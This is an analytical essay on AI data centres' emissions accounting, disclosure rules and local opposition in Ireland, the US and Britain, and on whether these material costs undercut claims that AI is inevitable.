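Press coverage in July 2026 gave yearly emissions rises of 25 per cent for Google, 16 per cent for Amazon and 64 per cent for Meta. PPC Land's *Google cuts operational emissions 2% as AI supply chain emissions rise 25%* shows that the Google figure covers only supply chain emissions, and Trellis reports that the company's total emissions rose 18 per cent. This error is a good reason to treat the Amazon and Meta figures as unconfirmed and not to rank the three companies by these numbers.

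### Two ways to count the same electricity

Google announced in *Read our 11th annual Environmental Report* (Brandt, 2026) that its operational emissions fell by 2 per cent in 2025. Its electricity use rose by 37 per cent in the same year. Emissions can fall while electricity use rises under market-based accounting, which credits a company for the clean power it buys.

A hypothetical company uses electricity from a grid that emits 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour. It increases its electricity use by half and more than doubles its wind power contracts.

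| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity used (MWh) | 100 | 150 |
| Clean power under contract (MWh) | 50 | 110 |
| Location-based emissions (tonnes) | 40 | 60 |
| Market-based emissions (tonnes) | 20 | 16 |

The location-based figure, calculated by multiplying all the electricity used by the grid's average emissions, rises by 50 per cent. The market-based figure falls by 20 per cent because it leaves out the power under contract. If the contracts paid for wind farms that nobody would otherwise have built, the lower number reflects a real benefit that the location-based method does not count. If the company only bought certificates from an old hydroelectric dam, other customers have less clean power to claim and total emissions do not fall. Timing also matters because a solar farm can generate as much electricity as a data centre uses over a year but supply none at night.

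Google's parent company, Alphabet, reports emissions of 15.1 million tonnes from electricity and other purchased energy in 2025 by the location-based method, but 2.8 million by the market-based one. Google's electricity use rose 37 per cent that year, so the location-based figure must have risen too unless the grids it uses became more than a quarter cleaner. According to figures from Elsworth and colleagues, those grids became only about 6 per cent cleaner from 2023 to 2024, while Google's market-based emissions per unit of electricity fell by 30 per cent.

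Alphabet publishes both numbers but puts the lower one in the headline. Naughton's verb "mime" is fair if the contracts behind the lower number change nothing.

Running its own data centres on clean power does little to cut a company's supply-chain emissions. At Google, the growth in these emissions comes mainly from computing hardware, steel, concrete and other building supplies. Computer Weekly reported the same pattern a year earlier, when emissions from Google's purchased energy fell by 11 per cent and those from its supply chain rose by 22 per cent. MIT Technology Review found a similar pattern at Microsoft in 2024, where electricity for AI added nothing to emissions "at least on paper" and construction was the more likely cause of the increase.

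### The companies' defence

Google's answer begins with the agreements it signed in 2025 for more than 12 gigawatts of new clean power capacity. Brandt compares their output, once everything is running, to a year's power for a country the size of Greece. Google also aims to match its demand with carbon-free electricity in every hour and every region, which is much stricter than matching yearly totals and addresses the objection about solar power at night. ESG Today's *Google Cuts Operational Emissions, But Says Moonshot Climate Goals “Getting Harder”* quotes the company's admission that "reaching our climate moonshot is getting harder".

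Google also estimates that its 2025 footprint would have been five times larger without its efforts to cut emissions. That may well be right, but the estimate assumes that Google would have grown just as fast without those efforts, so it doesn't address Naughton's doubt about the growth itself.

The second part of the defence is efficiency, and energy use per prompt has fallen. But Google has not published the number of prompts or the average energy each one uses, so outsiders can't work out Gemini's total energy use.

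The companies' third argument is that AI will cut emissions elsewhere, for example by helping people run buildings or power grids with less waste. In *Not greenwashing, but still…*, Le Goff (2025) points out that AI also creates "enabled emissions" when it speeds up polluting activities. A company that claims credit for a customer's greener buildings should also count the emissions from the extra oil its software helps another customer extract. Both the savings and the added emissions are hard to measure, and companies have an obvious reason to publish only the savings. Le Goff calls the industry's disclosures "selective transparency", which I think is more accurate than "coy".

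### Disclosure law

Naughton called for legislation in his 2024 column. In February of that year, Senator Ed Markey had introduced a bill in the US Congress to study AI's environmental effects and set up a voluntary reporting system, but it did not become law. The United States still has no federal rule that makes data centres publish their water or energy use. The Securities and Exchange Commission adopted climate disclosure rules for listed companies in March 2024, suspended them within weeks and stopped defending them in court a year later. A 2023 California law goes further, requiring companies with revenue above $1 billion that do business in the state to publish their emissions, though not their water use. Reporting starts in 2026 with emissions from companies' own operations and electricity, and extends to their supply chains in 2027.

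The European Union requires the most disclosure. Operators of all but the smallest data centres must report their energy and water use, renewable power and use of waste heat each year, although the EU publishes only totals, not figures for individual sites. Slaughter and May's *It's not easy being green* describes a separate directive on company reporting, which covers supply chain emissions where they are material and could include those from training and running AI models. Lawmakers have since narrowed it to larger companies. The EU's AI Act also requires developers of general-purpose models to document how much energy a model used, but they give the figures to regulators and need not publish them.

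Britain requires large companies to report their energy use and emissions, but it has no rules for data centres comparable to the EU's. Alejandro Gallego-Schmid told a committee of the UK Parliament that the country does not collect even these "basics", and that it should also find out when data centres use water and whether that water is drinkable. The Commons Environmental Audit Committee took evidence on data centres until April 2026. Paulley, a lawyer at Gowling WLG, expects the government to insist that new sites fit its environmental goals. Alexander reports that in May a House of Lords committee recommended requiring planners to consult water companies before they approve a data centre.

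## Do the costs undercut claims that AI is inevitable and beneficial?

Better disclosure is useful only if people still have a decision to make. Naughton insists that they do, and calls the opposite view technological determinism. In his blog post *Tech determinism and its consequences*, he defines it as the belief that technology "is what really drives history". He suspects that this belief explains Silicon Valley's indifference to the harm its products do, since people who think a technology will prevail regardless see no reason to steer it. Determinism also leaves no room for politics, which is how societies make choices together.

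In another post, *Automation isn't just about technology*, Naughton describes two versions of the belief. The first is that technologies develop by an internal logic, so once computers were powerful and data plentiful, somebody was bound to invent machine learning. The second is that technology also drives the rest of history, and he thinks most people are "infected" with this second version. Someone could accept the claim about invention and still deny that AI must end up in every school and search engine.

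Naughton returned to the subject on 10 August 2024 in a column that ran under two headlines, *Don't trust the inevitability myth touted by the tech determinists* and *What opposition to delivery drones shows about big tech's disrespect for democracy*. He quotes L. M. Sacasas's claim that "all assertions of inevitability have agendas". It comes from *Resistance Is Futile* (2021), published in The Convivial Society, a newsletter on technology and culture. Sacasas argues there that companies gain from such assertions because people who think they can't stop something rarely try. One of his examples is Google Glass, a computer worn as spectacles. A software executive predicted that within three years it would seem "barbaric" to go without such glasses, but the product never caught on. Because people forget failures like this one, the technologies that succeed seem to have been inevitable.

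A self-interested prediction can still be true, as when an oil company predicts that the world will burn oil next year. Sacasas gives a better reason for suspicion in The Convivial Society's *Manufactured Inevitability and the Need for Courage*, which is that people who call AI inevitable often work hard to impose it. Ohio State University has mandated its use, and Purdue University is making "AI competency" a condition of graduating. If everyone were going to adopt AI anyway, these rules would be unnecessary. The argument is weaker against companies, because a company that is certain AI will spread may still spend billions to make sure that it profits and its rivals don't.

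### The drones of Canberra

Naughton's counterexample is a trial of delivery drones by Wing, a company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. He takes the story from *Resisting technological inevitability* (Zenz and Powles, 2024). In July 2018 Wing began flying coffee, snacks and other small items to homes in Bonython, a Canberra suburb of about 4,000 people. The drones were audible to far more residents than the 164 who could use the service.

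Some of them formed Bonython Against Drones. They knocked on doors, lobbied politicians and used freedom of information requests to obtain more than 1,100 pages of government documents. They found that 80 per cent of the residents they spoke to opposed the trial, while Wing reported that only 40 per cent of its feedback was negative. The territory's legislature opened an inquiry, whose chair asked the group's convenor whether quieter, safer and properly regulated drones would win people over. The convenor said no. Zenz and Powles admire this answer because officials had been asking how to accommodate the drones, but the residents wanted to discuss whether to have them at all.

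Naughton says the campaign "paid off" when Wing left Canberra in August 2023, but he leaves out the four years before that. Wing ended the Bonython trial in February 2019, a few weeks early, but by April it had started a commercial service in the north of the city. It was still flying there in 2023, when it said it now operated from shopping centres and could not find a suitable one in Canberra. By then it had expanded in Queensland, where Logan residents had complained individually but never organised.

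Zenz and Powles conclude that Bonython's resistance "falsifies the logic of inevitability". It shows that a community can refuse a new technology, but it doesn't refute the prediction that delivery drones will spread, since they did spread to Queensland.

### An argument from material costs

Naughton mentions AI only briefly in his column about drones and does not discuss energy or data centres there. The following argument combines that column with his columns on AI's physical costs, and he has not made it in this form himself.

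1. AI everywhere would need very large amounts of electricity, water, land and equipment.
2. Companies can get these only with planning permits, grid connections, water rights and, in the end, public consent.
3. People can refuse whatever depends on their consent.
4. So AI everywhere is a choice.

The costs alone don't show that AI is avoidable, since something can be expensive and still inevitable, as old age is. The argument depends on the second premise, where Naughton's work on energy and water adds to the drone example. Wing needed a warehouse and permission to fly, whereas a large data centre needs hundreds of megawatts, which gives the grid operator, the water company and the local council each a chance to refuse.

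The second premise is true of new data centres but less so of the AI that already exists. Anyone can download a small open model and run it on a laptop without planning permission. Rising efficiency weakens the premise further. The IEA reports that energy per task is falling tenfold a year. If that continues, a country that froze its data centres' electricity use for two years could run a hundred times as many of the same tasks at the end, provided operators replaced their chips and software. Refusal can therefore limit how much AI people use, but probably by less than campaigners expect.

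A bigger problem is that "people can refuse" might mean that each place can refuse or that all of them can refuse together. Suppose a company has 20 suitable sites and each has a 90 per cent chance of refusing. If the decisions are independent, the chance that at least one accepts is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 per cent. In practice they are not independent, since campaigners learn from each other and a national law can close many sites at once. But the company needs only one site to accept, so local vetoes are much less likely to stop it than the chance of refusal at any one site would suggest.

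Competition makes a joint refusal even harder. Two governments might both prefer fewer data centres, but both build them because each fears that if it refuses alone, the other will get the investment and the computing power. This is a prisoner's dilemma, which Sacasas himself names as one of the forces behind the adoption of AI. The British government used this reasoning in August 2026, when the Green Party leader, Zack Polanski, called for a freeze on data centre approvals in England. It replied that a pause would lose investment and leave the country dependent on overseas computing for sensitive data (Eardley and Belli, 2026, *Greens call for temporary ban on new data centres*).

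I think this is the best case for inevitability, but the driving force in it is rivalry between governments and firms rather than technology. Governments have escaped such traps before by agreeing to act together, as they did over the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. They don't seem close to a similar agreement on data centres.

### What opposition has achieved

Ireland has refused the most data centres, and for the longest time. According to ABC News' *Ireland embraced data centers that the AI boom needs*, data centres used 21 per cent of the country's electricity in 2023, more than all its urban homes. The grid operator feared blackouts and halted new data centres near Dublin until 2028. One finished building stood empty because it had no grid connection. Soon after a campaigner against data centres won a seat on a south Dublin council, the council rejected a Google project,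 and Google appealed.

In November 2021 the energy regulator tightened its criteria for connecting data centres so much that they worked as a moratorium. It never declared one and, as the law firm William Fry explains in *CRU publishes long awaited final policy on data centre connections*, considered one inappropriate. The regulator replaced the criteria in December 2025. DLA Piper's *New Irish Large Energy Users Connection Policy* (2026) sets out the new conditions for large sites, which include new renewable generation equal to at least 80 per cent of their yearly demand and their own generation, on site or nearby, that can run when needed.

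Dublin's limits pushed companies elsewhere. The Irish Times' *Computing giants ‘pivoting away’ from ‘constrained’ Dublin as data centre hub* (2026) attributes the shift to the availability of power and grid access, and Amazon had been hinting since 2024 that it might invest outside Ireland. Even so, an Irish parliamentary committee heard in September that data centres could account for about 35 per cent of national demand by 2035, according to The Irish Times' *New data centres designed for AI* (2026). Four years of refusal delayed the growth and changed its terms but, if that projection is right, did not end it.

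In the United States, opposition to data centres grew quickly in 2026. On 1 July, Siegel and Portuondo (2026), in *Data center moratorium still has few takers on Capitol Hill*, found little support in Congress for a national pause on building them. By the end of that month, Siegel (2026) reported in *Pallone plots data center crackdown* that Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House energy committee, was threatening a pause if his party won the House. The Democrats won both chambers in November, after a campaign in which data centres were a major issue. At a press conference on 17 November, reported in Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026), current and incoming House Democrats called for the bill introduced by Senator Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, which would stop construction until Congress passes a law that protects the public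 from AI's dangers.

That bill is still a long way from becoming law. Brett Guthrie, the Republican who chairs the energy committee, remains firmly opposed, according to Patteson and Merino (2026) in *Daily on Energy*. President Trump wants more data centres and could veto a ban, and Congress would need a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override him.

Polls also show wide opposition. In the NBC News poll, 69 per cent of Americans said they would oppose an AI data centre near them, and in an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, 64 per cent said AI is developing too fast. But many people evidently object to a nearby data centre and still use a chatbot every day. The NBC question measures willingness to refuse a local site, and a refusal may only move the data centre to another town.

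British campaigners have had less success. Cottle-Hunkin's petition, *Introduce urgent moratorium on AI Data Centres and BESS*, had 32,762 signatures when the government answered it, or soon after. The answer, dated 17 September 2026, begins "We will not pause data centre or BESS approvals" (BESS are large battery stores). The petition exempts the government's AI Growth Zones, so even its supporters were asking to allow data centres in some places but not others. The government does accept, in words quoted by Hegarty (2026) in *Foxglove comment on UK Green Party's call to "put the brakes"*, that there should be no "blank cheque for Big Tech" and that developers must plan for clean power.

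None of these countries has stopped building data centres, but Ireland shows that a state can decide how fast they grow and on what conditions. The reconstructed argument is sound if its conclusion is about the scale and terms of AI's spread, but it does not prove that any one community, or even any one country, can choose a world without AI.

### From "flaky" to useful

Even if people can refuse AI, it doesn't follow that they should, but Naughton had a low opinion of what they would be giving up. He called the technology "flaky" and hoped it would fall into the "trough of disillusionment", a stage of the Gartner Hype Cycle, the consultancy Gartner's diagram of how expectations of new technologies change over time. Expectations rise from a "technology trigger" to a "peak of inflated expectations", drop into the trough, then climb a "slope of enlightenment" to a "plateau of productivity".

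Naughton opposes determinism, so it is odd that he puts his hopes in Gartner's hype cycle. Gartner marks a few technologies as likely to become obsolete along the way, but the standard path leads through the "trough of disillusionment" to widespread use. Gartner moved generative AI into the trough in 2025, which fulfilled Naughton's hope in a narrow sense, but people kept using it. Naughton reported 100 million ChatGPT users in his December 2023 column, and more than a billion people now use AI.

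"Flaky" was a fair description in 2023 and partly fair for a while after. In Prospect's *An AI-enabled world isn’t inevitable* (2025), a professor describes writing a program with Google's Gemini. It produced a lot of broken code and at one point stopped and suggested that he pay $29 for technical support, but he still finished in about a tenth of the time it would have taken him alone.

A Swedish randomised trial of breast cancer screening, which Gommers and colleagues published in January 2026, is much harder to dismiss. Among about 106,000 women, radiologists who used AI detected 80.5 per cent of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8 per cent for pairs of radiologists without it, and they raised no more false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12 per cent less common with AI, though that difference could be due to chance.

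That is a real benefit, and Naughton's hope that disillusionment with AI would spare the planet now looks unlikely to be fulfilled. But the screening result is weak support for using AI everywhere. Software that reads mammograms does one narrow job. In tests by Luccioni and colleagues, classifying 1,000 images took 0.007 kilowatt-hours on average. Even if a mammogram took a thousand times as much energy as one of those images, it would need only 7 watt-hours. A country could use AI in every screening clinic and build hardly any new data centres for it. Bonython's residents made much the same objection to Wing, which spoke of delivering emergency medicine while its drones brought coffee.

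### Who gains, who pays and what else the power could do

Judging net benefit means subtracting the costs from the benefits and comparing the result with other uses of the same resources. Suppose a data centre would bring a region benefits worth £100 million and costs of £60 million, including the damage from its emissions, for a net benefit of £40 million. If new homes could use the same grid connection and would bring a net benefit of £50 million, the region should prefer the homes.

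Naughton later said that the megawatts data centres use are unavailable for housing, and there is some evidence for this. The Scottish Greens claim on their campaign page *Stop hyper-scale data centres in Scotland* that three London boroughs had to freeze house building because data centres had affected local grid connections. They also say that 24 proposed Scottish sites could demand up to 6,000 megawatts, more than one and a half times Scotland's current peak demand. Developers will probably not build all of them, so that figure is an upper limit.

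AI's benefits and harms often fall on different people. A woman whose cancer is found early with AI benefits wherever the data centre is, while its neighbours have to live beside it and may pay more for electricity. A report covered in The Irish Times' *Households ‘put on the hook’ for cost of data centre expansion* (2026) suggests that Irish consumers pay disproportionately more for electricity than large data centres do. The US House has passed, by a large majority, a bill that would make state regulators consider charging data centres for the cost of their power, according to News From The States' *Trump likes data centers. Congress seems stuck* (2026). Such charges could leave households no worse off and would test the companies' confidence that AI is worth what it costs.

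Jobs are the benefit local people hear about most, and job estimates differ widely. Stan (2026) reports in *Burnham won’t pause UK data centres as jobs claims disputed* that Verdant expects British data centres to create a quarter of the jobs that techUK projects. The Dublin campaigner who opposed Google's project said it would employ only about 50 people.

Exaggerated costs also distort the account. In *The Guardian’s data centre reporting is needlessly hysterical*, O'Malley (2026) examines a story about a 600-megawatt campus planned at East Havering, on the edge of London. *The Guardian* compared the campus's expected emissions of 1.2 million tonnes a year to 26,795 flights to New York, then corrected the number of flights to 8,480.

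O'Malley is more bothered by the 1.2 million tonnes, which came from the developer's own planning documents. The modellers took a 50-megawatt data centre running at full capacity all year, added about a third for cooling and other overheads, and multiplied the resulting 581 gigawatt-hours by 0.14 kilograms of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour. Scaled up to 600 megawatts, that gives about 0.98 million tonnes, most of the published total. O'Malley accepts the assumption of full capacity, but the result also depends heavily on the carbon intensity. If the grid met the government's 2030 target of 50 grams, the same electricity would emit about 0.35 million tonnes. O'Malley isn't neutral, because he wants Britain to build more data centres for national security, but he is right that readers can't see these choices in a single number. The British government's deleted forecast had a much larger error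 in the other direction, putting emissions too low.

The most hopeful reply to Naughton also depends on cleaner electricity. Eamon Ryan, a former Irish environment minister and Green Party leader, argues in *The AI revolution is an opportunity for Ireland* (The Irish Times) that AI and clean energy can grow together. His first rule is to burn no more imported gas. He would put new data centres in energy parks with renewable power and batteries, and nearby factories would use their waste heat. AI models can run with slight communication delays, so the parks could be close to wind farms in the north, south and west instead of around Dublin. Ryan thinks this would get data centres 95 per cent of the way to zero emissions at relatively low cost, and that Ireland could sell the expertise abroad.

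Ireland's experience offers some support for this. An executive at Statkraft, a Norwegian company building wind turbines in the Irish Midlands, told the Associated Press that falling electricity demand makes it harder to build renewables in much of mainland Europe, whereas in Ireland data centres help keep demand growing. But the *Prospect* essay cites a Harvard preprint which found that the electricity American data centres use is 48 per cent more carbon-intensive than the national average.

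Ireland's new rules also fall short of Ryan's plan. A data centre that draws 100 megawatts all year uses 876 gigawatt-hours, and the 80 per cent requirement leaves 175 gigawatt-hours uncovered. If gas supplied those at about 0.4 kilograms of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, the site would emit 70,000 tonnes a year, and more whenever gas had to replace wind power. Three environmental groups are challenging the policy because it lets data centres rely on fossil fuels. The Irish Times' *High Court begins hearing challenge to data centre energy policy* (2026) reports that the hearing opened on 17 November.

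Ryan treats AI's growth as settled and asks only "whether we can deliver it in a smart, clean and safe way". The convenor in Bonython refused to let the inquiry narrow the question like that. Ryan's answer may well be better for Ireland than a ban, but a government that adopts it should still be willing to turn down a data centre that can't meet his conditions.
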